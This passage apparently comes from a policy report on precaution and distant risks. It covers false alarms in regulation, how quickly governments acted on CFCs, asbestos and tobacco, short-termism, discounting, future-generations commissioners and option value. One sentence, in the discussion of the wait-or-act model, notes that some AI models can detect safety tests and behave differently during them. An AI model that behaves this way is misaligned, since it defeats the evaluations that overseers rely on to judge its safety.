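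It would have to cover almost everyone, though. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) that one successful laboratory anywhere would be enough, and that there may be few reliable signs that someone is close. They advise the United States to begin with China, and to start on legislation and treaties now because these take longest. Their advice also covers weapons, which Asilomar left out, because they expect some governments might see mirror life as one.

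### How often are early warnings wrong?

Most of these cases are famous because the danger was real, which makes early action look wise. The European Environment Agency's *Introduction* to the second volume of *Late lessons* (2013) acknowledges that most of its cases are "false negatives", meaning that a warning existed and nobody acted. According to slides from CHE (2013), a network on health and the environment, the authors asked of each case when the first plausible warning appeared, what people did with it and what others could learn. Anyone who looks back from a known disaster will nearly always find a warning. Factory inspectors were reporting many suspected hazards in 1898, and a fair test of early warnings would need to include those that proved wrong.

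While preparing the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases themselves in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They drew on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), which found 88 alleged false alarms through a literature search and interviews with experts.

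Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence had shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Four of the 88 cases met both conditions. About a third of the 88 were real risks, such as acid rain, which damaged some American mountain forests. In another third, the science was unsettled. The rest included alarms that led to no regulation, such as the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, and cases in which critics had looked at only one of several dangers.

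The four false alarms were:

- a US decision in 1971 to plant extra maize because officials expected a crop disease to return
- the mass vaccination of Americans against swine flu in 1976
- a US warning label on the sweetener saccharin, from 1977
- the reluctance of US regulators to allow the irradiation of food, which kills germs

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers and that fear of false alarms is "misplaced". Their count of 88 cases does show that critics of precaution had described many real or unresolved dangers as myths. But it can't be used to work out how often precautionary rules are mistaken, because the cases are ones that critics chose to complain about, and most come from a few books. To estimate the rate of false alarms, someone would have to take a complete list of precautionary rules and check how each turned out.

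The tests also tend to produce a low count. They exclude cases where the science is unsettled, although some of these suspected dangers will presumably prove harmless. If all of them did, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 33 of the 88 cases, or 38%. The tests also exclude very expensive rules against small but real dangers, which are what many critics mean by overregulation. Finally, a successful ban can keep researchers from finding out that it was unnecessary, because it leaves nobody exposed for them to study.

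Nuclear power shows how much the definition matters. John Graham, a prominent American critic of the precautionary principle, argued that fear of accidents stopped the US from building reactors and left it dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reject the example because no regulator formally banned new reactors, and because rising costs had already led companies to cancel orders. Cost probably did matter more than fear. But Hansen and Tickner answer Graham by listing the dangers and expenses of nuclear power, without weighing them against the harm from the coal that power companies burned instead. Yet they write in the same chapter that judging whether a rule was a mistake requires this comparison.

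The European Environment Agency's chapter *More or less precaution?* attributes much of the opposition to companies protecting short-term profits and to scientists who demand very strong evidence before they accept a cause. The tobacco case shows that both exist, but neither explains the swine flu vaccine, which was an honest mistake that harmed people.

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus resembling the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. New strains of flu had always led to a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, at a cost of $135 million for the vaccine. About 40 million people got the vaccine, no epidemic came, and some people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can paralyse and occasionally kill. The government stopped the programme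 in December.

The decision was more reasonable than the outcome suggests. The pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion, about 29 times the price of the vaccine. If the vaccine could have prevented half of such a loss, the spending was worthwhile as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%, ignoring side effects and the programme's other costs. The officials' clearer mistake was to neglect a cheaper option. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, but the minutes record no real discussion of the idea. According to some accounts, the head of the Center for Disease Control and a few others dismissed it during a break because distributing the vaccine would take too long once an epidemic had begun.

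The saccharin label shows that rules based on false alarms can also take a long time to remove. Rats that ate large amounts of saccharin developed bladder cancer, but researchers later found that the mechanism did not apply to people. Because a statute required the label, it stayed on packets for 23 years, until Congress repealed the requirement in 2000. By the same two tests, the early rules on recombinant DNA also look like a false alarm, but NIH removed most of them within about six years.

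### What separated the quick cases from the slow ones?

The next table shows how many years passed between the first warning and a binding measure taking effect, and compares four possible explanations for the difference. Some entries are rough judgements, and the measures vary greatly in strength.

| Case | Years | Firm science by then? | Visible harm by then? | Easy substitute? | Few producers? |
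|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror life, US funding ban | 2 | no | no | yes | nobody is making it |
| Recombinant DNA, US guidelines | 3 | no | no | yes, weakened bacteria | few laboratories |
| CFC spray cans, US ban | 4 | no | no | yes | yes |
| CFCs in all uses, Montreal Protocol | 15 | mostly | the Antarctic hole | for some uses | yes |
| Cigarettes, US labels | 16 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Nuclear weapons, Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 | yes | yes | no | yes |
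| Climate, Kyoto Protocol | 26 | mostly | some | for some uses | no |
| Asbestos, British dust rules | 34 | yes | yes | for some uses | fairly few |

Seven hand-picked risks are not enough to distinguish statistically between four explanations, but they are evidence against the simplest one, that governments act when they know enough. The three quickest measures came before the science was firm, and the slowest came afterward. This doesn't mean that ignorance helps. Recombinant DNA and mirror life were new or hypothetical when scientists warned about them, so few people's income depended on them, whereas asbestos and tobacco companies had large businesses to defend. This contrast fits the Collingridge dilemma, except that in the quick cases people used their early control even though they knew little.

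Visible harm does not explain the speed of action well either. Officials could see the victims of asbestos, but the fibres took so long to kill that each death seemed to reflect past conditions. The first bans on ozone-depleting chemicals came before any damage was visible. The Antarctic hole probably helped speed up the later phase-out, and visible harm prompted most of the fast rules during the pandemic and after the financial crisis. Visible harm seems to speed up action most when it follows soon after its cause.

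A ban is easier to enforce when there are few producers, and any reform can be hard when many organizations have to change. Bommasani and colleagues write that researchers warned about the internet's weak security in the 1970s, while it was still a government project. In 1988 a graduate student's runaway program infected 5 to 10% of all connected computers within a day. By the time governments took security seriously, thousands of companies and networks relied on the old design. Bommasani and colleagues see this as a missed opportunity, which is plausible, though a more secure internet might also have spread more slowly.

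Having few producers seems to make a risk easier to regulate only if those producers can accept the rule. A small group can also organise against it, as the American cigarette companies did. In 1946 only two governments really had to agree about nuclear weapons, and they failed.

The best evidence concerns substitutes, because CFCs allow a comparison within one case. Spray cans and refrigerators used similar chemicals from the same manufacturers, and the same scientific papers applied to both. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 but did not end CFC production for new refrigerators until 1996. The main difference was that only spray cans had a cheap alternative. A substitute did not guarantee a ban, however, since the European Community had the same alternatives to spray cans and chose a weaker measure.

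Governments can also influence whether substitutes exist. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, looked for replacements in the 1970s, cut back the work around 1980 when stricter American rules seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 when they seemed likely again. In March 1988, soon after scientists had confirmed the cause of the ozone hole, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. So the lack of a substitute in 1985 was partly a result of weak policy as well as a reason for it.

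A few companies lead the development of advanced AI, as a few led the production of CFCs, and Bommasani and colleagues do not assume that these AI companies will behave like tobacco companies. But a CFC manufacturer could sell a different refrigerant, while an AI company has no obvious substitute for its most capable models. Restrictions on those models are therefore likely to meet more resistance than restrictions on a particular use. The EU's ban on "nudification" systems passed within months, and like the ban on CFC spray cans, it covered something most companies could easily do without.

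## Why do governments put off action on distant risks?

Governments sometimes delay because they know too little about a risk, but ignorance cannot explain why they fail to act for decades on well-documented dangers such as asbestos. Another explanation is *political short-termism*, the tendency of governments to give too little weight to effects more than a few years away. Officials may understand a distant risk well and still have reasons of their own to leave it to their successors.

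Governments may put off action on a distant risk because they don't understand it or because they expect to lose votes by acting. More research helps with the first problem but not the second. The causes can also combine, since politicians may be wrong about what voters want.

### Where the incentives come from

Suppose a flood barrier costs $100 million now and will prevent $800 million of damage over forty years, starting in year six. A government that faces an election in four years must defend the spending before the barrier has prevented any damage. If it does nothing, another government will probably be in office when a flood happens.

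Lobbying adds to the problem when a policy's costs fall on a few organised groups. Suppose a rule would cost ten companies $10 million each and save ten million people $20 each. The public would gain twice what the companies lose, but each company has a good reason to hire lobbyists, and hardly anyone would spend an evening campaigning for $20. If the benefits are far in the future, many of the people who would gain have not been born, so they cannot vote or protest.

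Companies sometimes support long-term policies, however. In *The Conditionality of Political Short‐Termism*, a review of 57 studies, Ogami (2024) describes American electricity companies that lobbied for climate legislation in 2009 and 2010 because they owned a lot of renewable or gas-fired capacity. A long-term policy has a better chance if some existing companies would profit from it.

Governments also have trouble making promises that last. *Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008) gives the example of a government that raises taxes to build up a fund for later use. That government cannot stop its successors from spending the money on something else, and a longer wait gives more of them the chance. Expecting a promise to be broken can also do harm. A carbon tax that rises over twenty years should persuade companies to build cleaner factories, but a company that expects the next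 government to repeal the tax won't build one.

### Do voters reward preparation?

The best-known evidence comes from natural disasters in the United States. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares federal disaster spending with votes in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 across the country's 3,141 counties. It controls for lasting differences between counties, national conditions in each election year and each county's previous vote.

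Healy and Malhotra found that US voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. If relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. In a separate national calculation, they estimated that a 1% rise in relief spending, about $122 million, would win some 4,500 votes, or one for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on votes. The government also favoured relief, spending an average of $3.05 billion a year on it from 1985 to 2004, compared with $195 million on preparedness.

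Yet preparedness was a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, prevented $49.4 million of damage over the next four-year election cycle, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Flood defences keep preventing damage after that, though they wear out. Assuming annual interest of 4% and depreciation of 6%, Healy and Malhotra put the total saving at about $15 per dollar.

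The standard error of the underlying estimate gives that figure a 95% interval of roughly $3 to $27, even if the assumptions about interest and depreciation are right. The figure is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, and the next project might save less. Even so, the low end of the interval, $3 saved for each dollar spent, would be a good return.

Despite titling their paper "Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy", Healy and Malhotra concluded that short-sightedness was probably not why voters rewarded disaster relief but not preparedness. Relief in the year before an election had about the same effect on votes as relief over three years, and voters ignored even preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Relief won votes when it was paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not when it was spent on shared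 needs, such as clearing debris. Very little preparedness money went directly to individuals, so the data cannot show whether voters would have rewarded preparedness spending of that kind.

More recent surveys suggest that voters like preparation more than their votes imply. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. Asked to choose a priority, 69% picked prevention and 20% picked relief. The survey also described hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending on prevention raised support for a governor 3.3 times as much as spending on relief did. A second survey in 2023, after public attention to COVID-19 had faded, found the same strong preference for prevention.

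People can easily favour prevention in a survey, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, American voters approved 82% of state referendums devoted to disaster prevention, compared with about 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. But only eleven of the referendums were devoted to disaster prevention, and one more defeat would have put their approval rate slightly below the average.

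Both sets of results can be right, because everyone in the survey knew what the governor had done, whereas few voters in a real election know how much their government spent on flood defences. Voters are also more likely to remember a relief cheque than a flood that a barrier prevented.

An experiment in Malawi supports this explanation. In *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, Hartmann (2023) asked 810 people in flood-prone villages to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates. Respondents rewarded candidates more for working on relief than for working on a preparedness plan. But when they learned that a plan had limited flood damage, they valued this about as much as effective relief. So voters may reward preparation if they can see that it worked, which is difficult to see for a risk that has never caused a disaster.

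### Impatience or distrust?

People might also resist long-term policies because they care less about later benefits, or because they doubt the benefits will arrive. Jacobs and Matthews tried to separate these reasons in a 2008 survey of 1,067 American adults. Participants read about a plan to raise taxes and cut benefits slightly in Social Security, the public pension system, to avoid larger sacrifices later. The researchers randomly varied whether the system's trouble would start in 5, 10 or 40 years.

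Support was moderately lower when the benefits were 40 years away than when they were 5 years away, by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among people who thought the government wasted a lot of tax money, the same delay lowered willingness to pay by about 0.18. Among people with more trust in how the government spends money, the delay made no detectable difference. The published article, *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012), concludes that the bias towards the present comes largely from uncertainty.

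The evidence for distrust is weaker than the evidence for delay. The researchers could not assign trust at random, so people who distrust the government may differ in other ways. Only one of three questions about trust gave this result, and it was clear only when people were asked whether they would pay for the plan themselves. Telling some participants that experts expected the plan to work hardly changed their confidence and did not reduce the effect of delay.

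Later findings on trust are mixed. Ogami describes several studies in which people with more trust gave more support to long-term investment. But in a Finnish experiment, support dropped significantly for benefits 20 to 30 years away, whether or not people trusted politicians. Impatience is also only a partial explanation. *Measuring time preferences in large surveys* reports that people's patience predicted their support for a local project with delayed benefits, but not for more complex long-term policies.

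### What politicians believe

Politicians act on what they think voters want. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2024), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, repeatedly surveyed more than 1,500 elected politicians and asked them to choose between short-term and long-term solutions to a local problem. Those who thought voters cared about the short term were much more likely to choose the short-term solution. If politicians misjudge voters, some delay comes from a mistake that better information could correct. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief by the 2035 Initiative, reports that American legislators typically underestimate public interest in preparedness.

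Sheffer and colleagues found no sign that politicians became more short-sighted as an election approached. According to Ogami, democracies pass fewer climate laws in election years, but members of the US House of Representatives are more likely to vote for environmental laws just before an election. Giving politicians longer terms might therefore do less than expected to make them act on distant risks.

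Compensating people who lose from a policy may help more. Ogami cites a study which found that American legislators were generally less likely to vote for policies such as carbon taxes if their districts had many jobs in carbon-intensive industries, but that generous unemployment benefits reduced their reluctance. Germany likewise won agreement to end coal power by 2038 partly by promising large payments to the affected regions and companies. Compensation is expensive and can reward companies for resisting, but it addresses the objections of those who can block a policy now.

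### How discounting shrinks distant harm

Governments can also undervalue the future through their own calculations. Economists usually convert a later loss into a *present value* with the formula

PV = H / (1 + r)^t

where H is the size of the harm, r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years until it happens. The table shows what a loss of $1 trillion is worth today.

| Discount rate | Loss in 10 years | Loss in 100 years |
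|---|---|---|
| 1% | $905 billion | $370 billion |
| 3% | $744 billion | $52 billion |
| 7% | $508 billion | $1.2 billion |

At a discount rate of 7%, a government should spend no more than $1.2 billion today to prevent a certain loss of $1 trillion in a century, but at 1% it should be willing to spend about 320 times as much. The choice of rate can decide whether a climate policy seems worthwhile. Governments do use rates in this range. In 2003 the White House budget office told US agencies to calculate the costs and benefits of major rules at both 3% and 7%.

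Discounting future money makes sense because money invested today can grow. If investments reliably earn 3% a year, $52 billion invested now will grow to $1 trillion in a century, and the people alive then could use it to repair the damage. This works only if someone sets the money aside, no later government spends it, and money can repair the harm, which it cannot do when a species has gone extinct.

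The philosophical dispute is about welfare. Economists often break down the discount rate as

r = δ + ηg

where g is the growth rate of consumption per person and η measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. The remaining term, δ, is the *rate of pure time preference*, which reduces the weight of someone's welfare simply because it comes later. If δ were 3%, one death today would count for more than nineteen deaths in a hundred years.

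The economist Frank Ramsey called this kind of discounting "ethically indefensible" in 1928. The philosopher Derek Parfit later argued that distance in time matters no more in itself than distance in space. On their view, suffering is equally bad whenever it occurs. Defenders of a positive rate answer that there may be so many future people that giving them equal weight would require the present generation to sacrifice nearly everything. Parfit replied that there may be a limit to how much anyone must sacrifice, but that this is no reason to count later suffering as less bad. His reply seems right, because the same limit would apply to helping people alive now.

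In his 2006 review for the British government, the climate economist Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1%, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, and used a total discount rate of about 1.4%. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, used 1.5% for δ and a total of about 5.5%. A loss of $1 trillion in a century is worth about $249 billion today at Stern's rate and $4.7 billion at Nordhaus's. Only about a third of the difference between the rates comes from δ. The rest comes from their assumptions about how fast people will get richer and how much less a dollar is worth to a richer person.

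Discounting matters much less if the harm may come within a decade, as some researchers fear for advanced AI. Raising the discount rate from 1% to 7% reduces the present value of a harm ten years away by less than half. Raising the probability of disaster from 1% to 10% makes the expected harm ten times larger, so a government would do better to argue about the probability. However, the discount rate still matters a lot if the harm is permanent. A loss of $1 trillion every year forever, starting a year from now, has a present value of $100 trillion at 1% but only about $14 trillion at 7%.

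Ordinary discounting also can't explain why the United States spent so little on disaster preparedness. Healy and Malhotra's estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness saved $15 already accounts for 4% interest, and about half of the saving came within one election cycle.

### Institutions that speak for the future

Several countries have tried to counter short-termism by appointing someone to represent future generations. Wales has the best-documented example. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The Act also created a Future Generations Commissioner to advise those bodies and review their work.

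The Act's results after ten years are mixed. *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a report by the Welsh Parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee, found good practice in places but no system-wide change. Wales's auditor general similarly found that the Act was "changing conversations" and influencing some decisions, but that some public bodies had given it little or no explicit thought.

It is hard to know what would have happened without the Act. In 2019, for example, the Welsh government cancelled a motorway that the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had opposed. But First Minister Mark Drakeford said the government could not afford the road and that it would do too much environmental damage. The pandemic and Brexit also disrupted long-term plans.

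The commissioner has little power or money. The office's budget is about £1.6 million a year, while the public sector it advises spends almost £30 billion. Its strongest power is the formal review of a public body, which it has used only twice. Campaigners told the committee that no one had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. The committee wants the next government to consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges. Some health and local government organisations prefer the present system because they fear that stricter enforcement would replace cooperation with box-ticking.

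The Welsh government also funds the office that is supposed to watch it, and accounting rules prevent the commissioner from saving money from one year to the next to pay for reviews. The committee therefore suggested that parliament should appoint and fund the commissioner. Even the long-term aims can change with an election. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) notes that a new government will set new well-being objectives, although the seven broad goals in the Act remain.

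Finland took a milder approach in 1993, when its parliament created a Committee for the Future made up of seventeen of its own members. The committee studies long-term trends and responds to a government report on the future, but it doesn't normally handle bills. It cannot make politicians act, but it can keep them better informed, which helps if they delay out of ignorance.

Offices with more power have not lasted as long. In 2001 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a commissioner who could demand information from the government and ask for time to comment on bills. Near the end of a session, asking for time could threaten a bill's passage. Some members thought the commissioner interfered too much, and the Knesset appointed no successor when his term ended in 2006. It later abolished the office. Hungary's parliament elected an ombudsman for future generations in 2008, who could investigate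 complaints and take part in court cases. In 2012 the government's reforms reduced the post to a deputy in the general ombudsman's office, with less independence.

These cases suggest that an office can't change decisions without power, but that having power makes the office enemies who can abolish it. Four cases are too few to establish this as a rule. Hungary's government was rewriting the whole constitution at the time and weakened other independent bodies too. Finland's committee may also have survived because its members are politicians and don't compete with parliament from outside.

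### May one majority bind the next?

Governments could protect such an office, or a long-term policy, by making it very hard to repeal. The democratic objection is that today's majority would then deny later voters a power it used itself. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living and that laws should expire after about nineteen years. Later voters will also know more. If the United States had written its first rules on recombinant DNA into the constitution, biologists might still be following precautions that proved unnecessary.

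It is also unclear who may speak for people who don't exist yet. They will presumably disagree with one another, as people do now, and they can't dismiss a representative who gets their wishes wrong. A commissioner for future generations could easily present personal opinions as the interests of those generations.

The usual reply is that every generation binds the next whether it passes laws or not. Later voters can repeal a bad law, but they can't bring back an extinct species or quickly remove carbon dioxide from the air. Germany's Constitutional Court used similar reasoning in 2021, when it ruled part of the country's climate law unconstitutional because it allowed so many emissions before 2030 that people might later have to accept drastic limits on their freedom. The court told parliament to set out how emissions would fall after 2030, but left it to choose the measures.

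This reply is convincing for harms that would permanently take choices away from later people. It is much less convincing for ordinary disputes about pensions or roads, which later voters can settle. It also gives more support to some safeguards than to others. For example, it supports requiring a government to publish the long-term effects of a decision, or to wait and consult before doing something irreversible. Later majorities can still change course under such rules, but a determined majority can also abolish the rules themselves, as the Knesset abolished its commissioner.

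## When is it better to act now, and when to wait and learn?

A government that takes the future seriously still faces the evidence dilemma of whether to act now or wait to learn more. A small model with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology does 100 units of harm if nobody restrains it. Full precaution today prevents all of that harm but leads to a loss of 10 units, including the benefits people give up. Never acting leads to an average loss of 20 units, so precaution is better than ignoring the risk.

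The government could also wait for researchers to find out whether the technology is dangerous. Let q be the probability that they give a reliable answer in time. Precaution then costs 15 instead of 10, because more people have come to depend on the technology, but the government pays only if the danger is real. With probability 1 − q, the point of no return comes before the answer, and a dangerous technology does its full harm. The expected cost of waiting is

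0.2 × [15q + 100(1 − q)] = 20 − 17q

Waiting is cheaper than acting now if this is less than 10, which requires q to be above about 0.59. Knowledge that arrives after the point of no return doesn't help. A government that wants to wait therefore needs a reason to expect an answer by a certain date, and scientific progress alone is not enough.

Research also has to produce an answer early enough for the government to respond. In the earlier example of an industrial chemical, the government needed the whole lead time to choose a measure and put it into effect, which left none for research. A government with slow procedures should therefore act on weaker evidence than a fast one.

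The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the model | Waiting is better if q is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.59 |
| The chance of danger is 10% | 0 |
| The chance of danger is 50% | 0.94 |
| The harm is 1,000 | 0.96 |
| Late precaution costs 40 | 0.83 |
| Researchers miss one danger in five | 0.74 |
| Researchers miss half of all dangers | never |

The last two rows matter for AI because some models can detect a safety test and behave differently during it. In this example, if a test misses half of the dangerous models, waiting for its result is a mistake even when it is certain to arrive in time.

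### Precaution that can be undone

So far, the government has paid the full 10 at once and could not get any of it back. Suppose that it can instead pay 4 now and 6 later, and cancel the second payment if researchers show that the technology is safe. The chance of this is 0.8q, so the expected cost of acting now falls to

10 − 4.8q

Waiting is now better only if q is above about 0.82. At q = 0.7, waiting leads to a loss of 8.1, compared with 10 for a precaution that the government can't reverse and about 6.6 for one that it can. So two people who agree on the danger and the state of the science can still disagree about whether to wait, if one has a reversible precaution in mind and the other an irreversible one.

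If the government could recover more than 8.75 of the 10, acting now would be better even if the answer were certain to come in time. The early rules on recombinant DNA had some of this advantage, unlike the saccharin label, which only Congress could remove.

### What information is worth

The *value of information* is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the decision-maker learns a fact first. If researchers could tell the government today whether the technology was dangerous, the government would pay 10 in one case out of five and nothing in the others, an average of 2. Without the answer it pays 10 either way, so the answer is worth 8.

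An answer is worth less if it may come too late. If it is certain to arrive in time, waiting costs 3 and the answer is worth 7. If it has only an even chance of arriving in time, waiting costs 11.5, so the government should act now. Once the government has acted, the answer is worth nothing if the precaution is irreversible, because the government can no longer change its decision. If it can cancel the second payment, the answer is worth 2.4. Reversible measures therefore make research more useful and mistakes cheaper.

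Research can also raise q. Increasing q from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers the cost of waiting by 1.7, so a government that plans to wait should be willing to spend up to 1.7 on research that achieves this increase. A government that waits without paying for research may give up the main advantage of waiting.

Economists worked out the general principle in the 1970s in studies of land use. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can be a reason to restrict an activity. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests, and proved that planners who replace uncertain amounts with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

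The reason is that a choice that keeps others open becomes more valuable when people expect to learn something. This extra value is its *option value*. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest that a government could preserve or clear for farming. The table shows a similar case with simpler invented numbers. The forest has an even chance of proving valuable, perhaps for its plants, and the government will know by the second period.

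| Choice | First period | Second period, valuable forest | Second period, ordinary forest | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear now | 60 | 120 | 120 | 180 |
| Preserve for good | 20 | 240 | 40 | 160 |
| Preserve now, decide later | 20 | 240 | 120, after clearing | 200 |

Preserving the forest for one period is better than either option in the first two rows, because the government can then keep the forest if it turns out to be valuable and clear it if it turns out to be ordinary. An analyst who compares only those two rows will recommend clearing it.

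The benefit of this flexibility can be measured in two ways. Learning raises the value of preservation by 40, from 160 to 200, but that is only 20 more than the 180 from the best choice without waiting. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the option values used in environmental economics and in finance are equivalent. The algebra works only if preserving would also have been the best choice without learning, which is not true of this forest. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, treats the two as separate measures. An analyst can use either, but must add the 40 to the 160, not to the 180.

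A positive option value doesn't always make it right to wait. If clearing the forest brought in 90 in the first period instead of 60, clearing it now would be worth 210 and be the best choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher never claimed otherwise. Irreversibility reduces the net benefit of an action, but the benefit may still be large enough to justify acting.

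The size of the option value varies a lot. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than how the analysts valued the forests' ordinary benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing now instead of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of what people would pay on average. People also seem to follow the principle when given a choice that tests it. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information will make less irreversible choices.

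### Irreversible harm and irreversible spending

Where harm could be permanent, option value can count both for and against strict rules, because money spent on prevention can also be impossible to recover. A power company that replaces a coal plant because of climate policy can't get its money back if the climate turns out to be less sensitive to carbon dioxide than scientists thought.

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, examined this conflict for pollutants that accumulate. The prospect of learning gives a government a reason to limit emissions more today, in case the damage proves serious and permanent, but also a reason to invest less in pollution control, in case the investment proves unnecessary. The better policy depends on which mistake would be harder to undo.

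Economists who have put both effects into climate models disagree about which is stronger. In some early simulations, the risk of wasting money on equipment mattered more than the accumulation of greenhouse gases, but the reverse was true in later work that allowed for avoidable catastrophes. The results depend partly on what each model includes, since a model without catastrophes leaves out the most important reason to act early.

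Governments can sometimes avoid part of the conflict by choosing a different measure. Kolstad's *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, published the same year, found that a temporary carbon tax might be better than a permanent one because it leaves more flexibility, the same advantage as in the model with two payments. But companies invest less when they expect a tax to end, and a government that promises to keep the tax to encourage investment may later regret it.

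Expecting better information doesn't always favour caution now, even when only the harmful action is irreversible. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) compares decisions by people who face the same uncertainty but expect to learn different amounts before their next choice.

In the simplest case, a person either makes an irreversible choice or keeps both options open. New information is useless after the irreversible choice, so the prospect of more of it can only favour keeping the options open. Epstein found the same for a planner who can turn farmland into highways but not back again. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land should become highway at first. An extra acre of farmland may turn out to be very valuable, but it can never be a burden, because the planner can pave it later. Better information makes very good and very bad surprises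 more common, and the planner gains from the good ones without losing from the bad ones.

With savings, the prospect of learning can favor either saving more or spending more now. Spending wealth is irreversible, so a saver who expects to learn which investments will do well has a reason to keep more money for them. But the saver will also invest better, and can therefore afford to spend more today. Which effect is stronger depends on η in the discount rate formula, which measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. Better information leads people to save more if η is below 1, and less if it is above 1, as climate economists often assume. If η is exactly 1, savings don't change. Epstein also found no general rule for a company that must buy equipment before it knows the price of its product.

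The prospect of learning more is a reason for early caution when the knowledge would mainly help people avoid a loss they could not otherwise repair. It is a reason for less caution when the knowledge would mainly make them better off whatever they did earlier. Research that will show whether a chemical is destroying the ozone layer is useful only if there is still an ozone layer to save, so it favours early caution. Research that is likely to produce a cheap way of removing carbon dioxide from the air favours less caution today. A government that relies on such research still needs to estimate how likely it is to succeed in time, and can easily overestimate its chances when the alternative is a tax.

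### Catastrophes and fat tails

In the model, a dangerous technology always does the same amount of harm, but real risks have many possible outcomes, and the rarest may matter most. If one bad outcome in twenty were a hundred times worse than the rest, the average harm would rise from 100 to 595. Waiting would then be better only if q were above 0.94.

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman thought that climate policy depended heavily on such outcomes. His paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) combined 22 studies of how far the planet would warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Together, they suggested about a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. Weitzman then allowed for extra gases from thawing permafrost and other sources. He estimated that if governments tightened their policies only gradually, the planet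 would have a 5% chance of warming by more than 10°C within about two centuries, and a 1% chance of warming by more than 20°C. He called these figures ballpark estimates.

The theoretical argument doesn't depend on them. If a quantity follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation, the chance that it lies more than five standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If researchers have to estimate the standard deviation from about ten observations, the chance is roughly 1 in 3,700, because the true spread may be larger than their estimate. Statisticians say this distribution has a *fat tail*, meaning that the probability of outcomes falls relatively slowly as they get more extreme. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it as thin as the bell curve's.

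Weitzman then compared how fast disasters become less likely as they get worse with how fast the value of extra consumption rises. If consumption is written as e^y, a disaster is a large negative value of y. With a fat tail, the probability falls roughly as 1/|y|^m, where m grows with the number of observations. The value of an extra unit of consumption to people who have almost nothing rises as e^(η|y|). An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the product of the two has no upper limit. People today should apparently be willing to give up almost anything for a little more consumption in the worst case. Weitzman named this result the *dismal theorem*.

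Weitzman avoided concluding that governments should spend everything they have by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which people or civilisation would not survive. He derived this minimum from how much people would pay to reduce the chance of death. With η at 2 and survival worth 100 times a person's yearly consumption, the minimum is about 1% of present consumption. If survival is worth 1,000 times yearly consumption, it is 0.1%. This makes the result finite, but it depends on a number that nobody knows how to choose.

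If Weitzman is right, governments may also learn less from waiting than they hope. Thirty more years of weather data would improve estimates of moderate warming but reveal little about how the climate behaves after 10°C of warming. It could be more useful to study the mechanisms of extreme warming, for example by measuring how much methane the permafrost holds.

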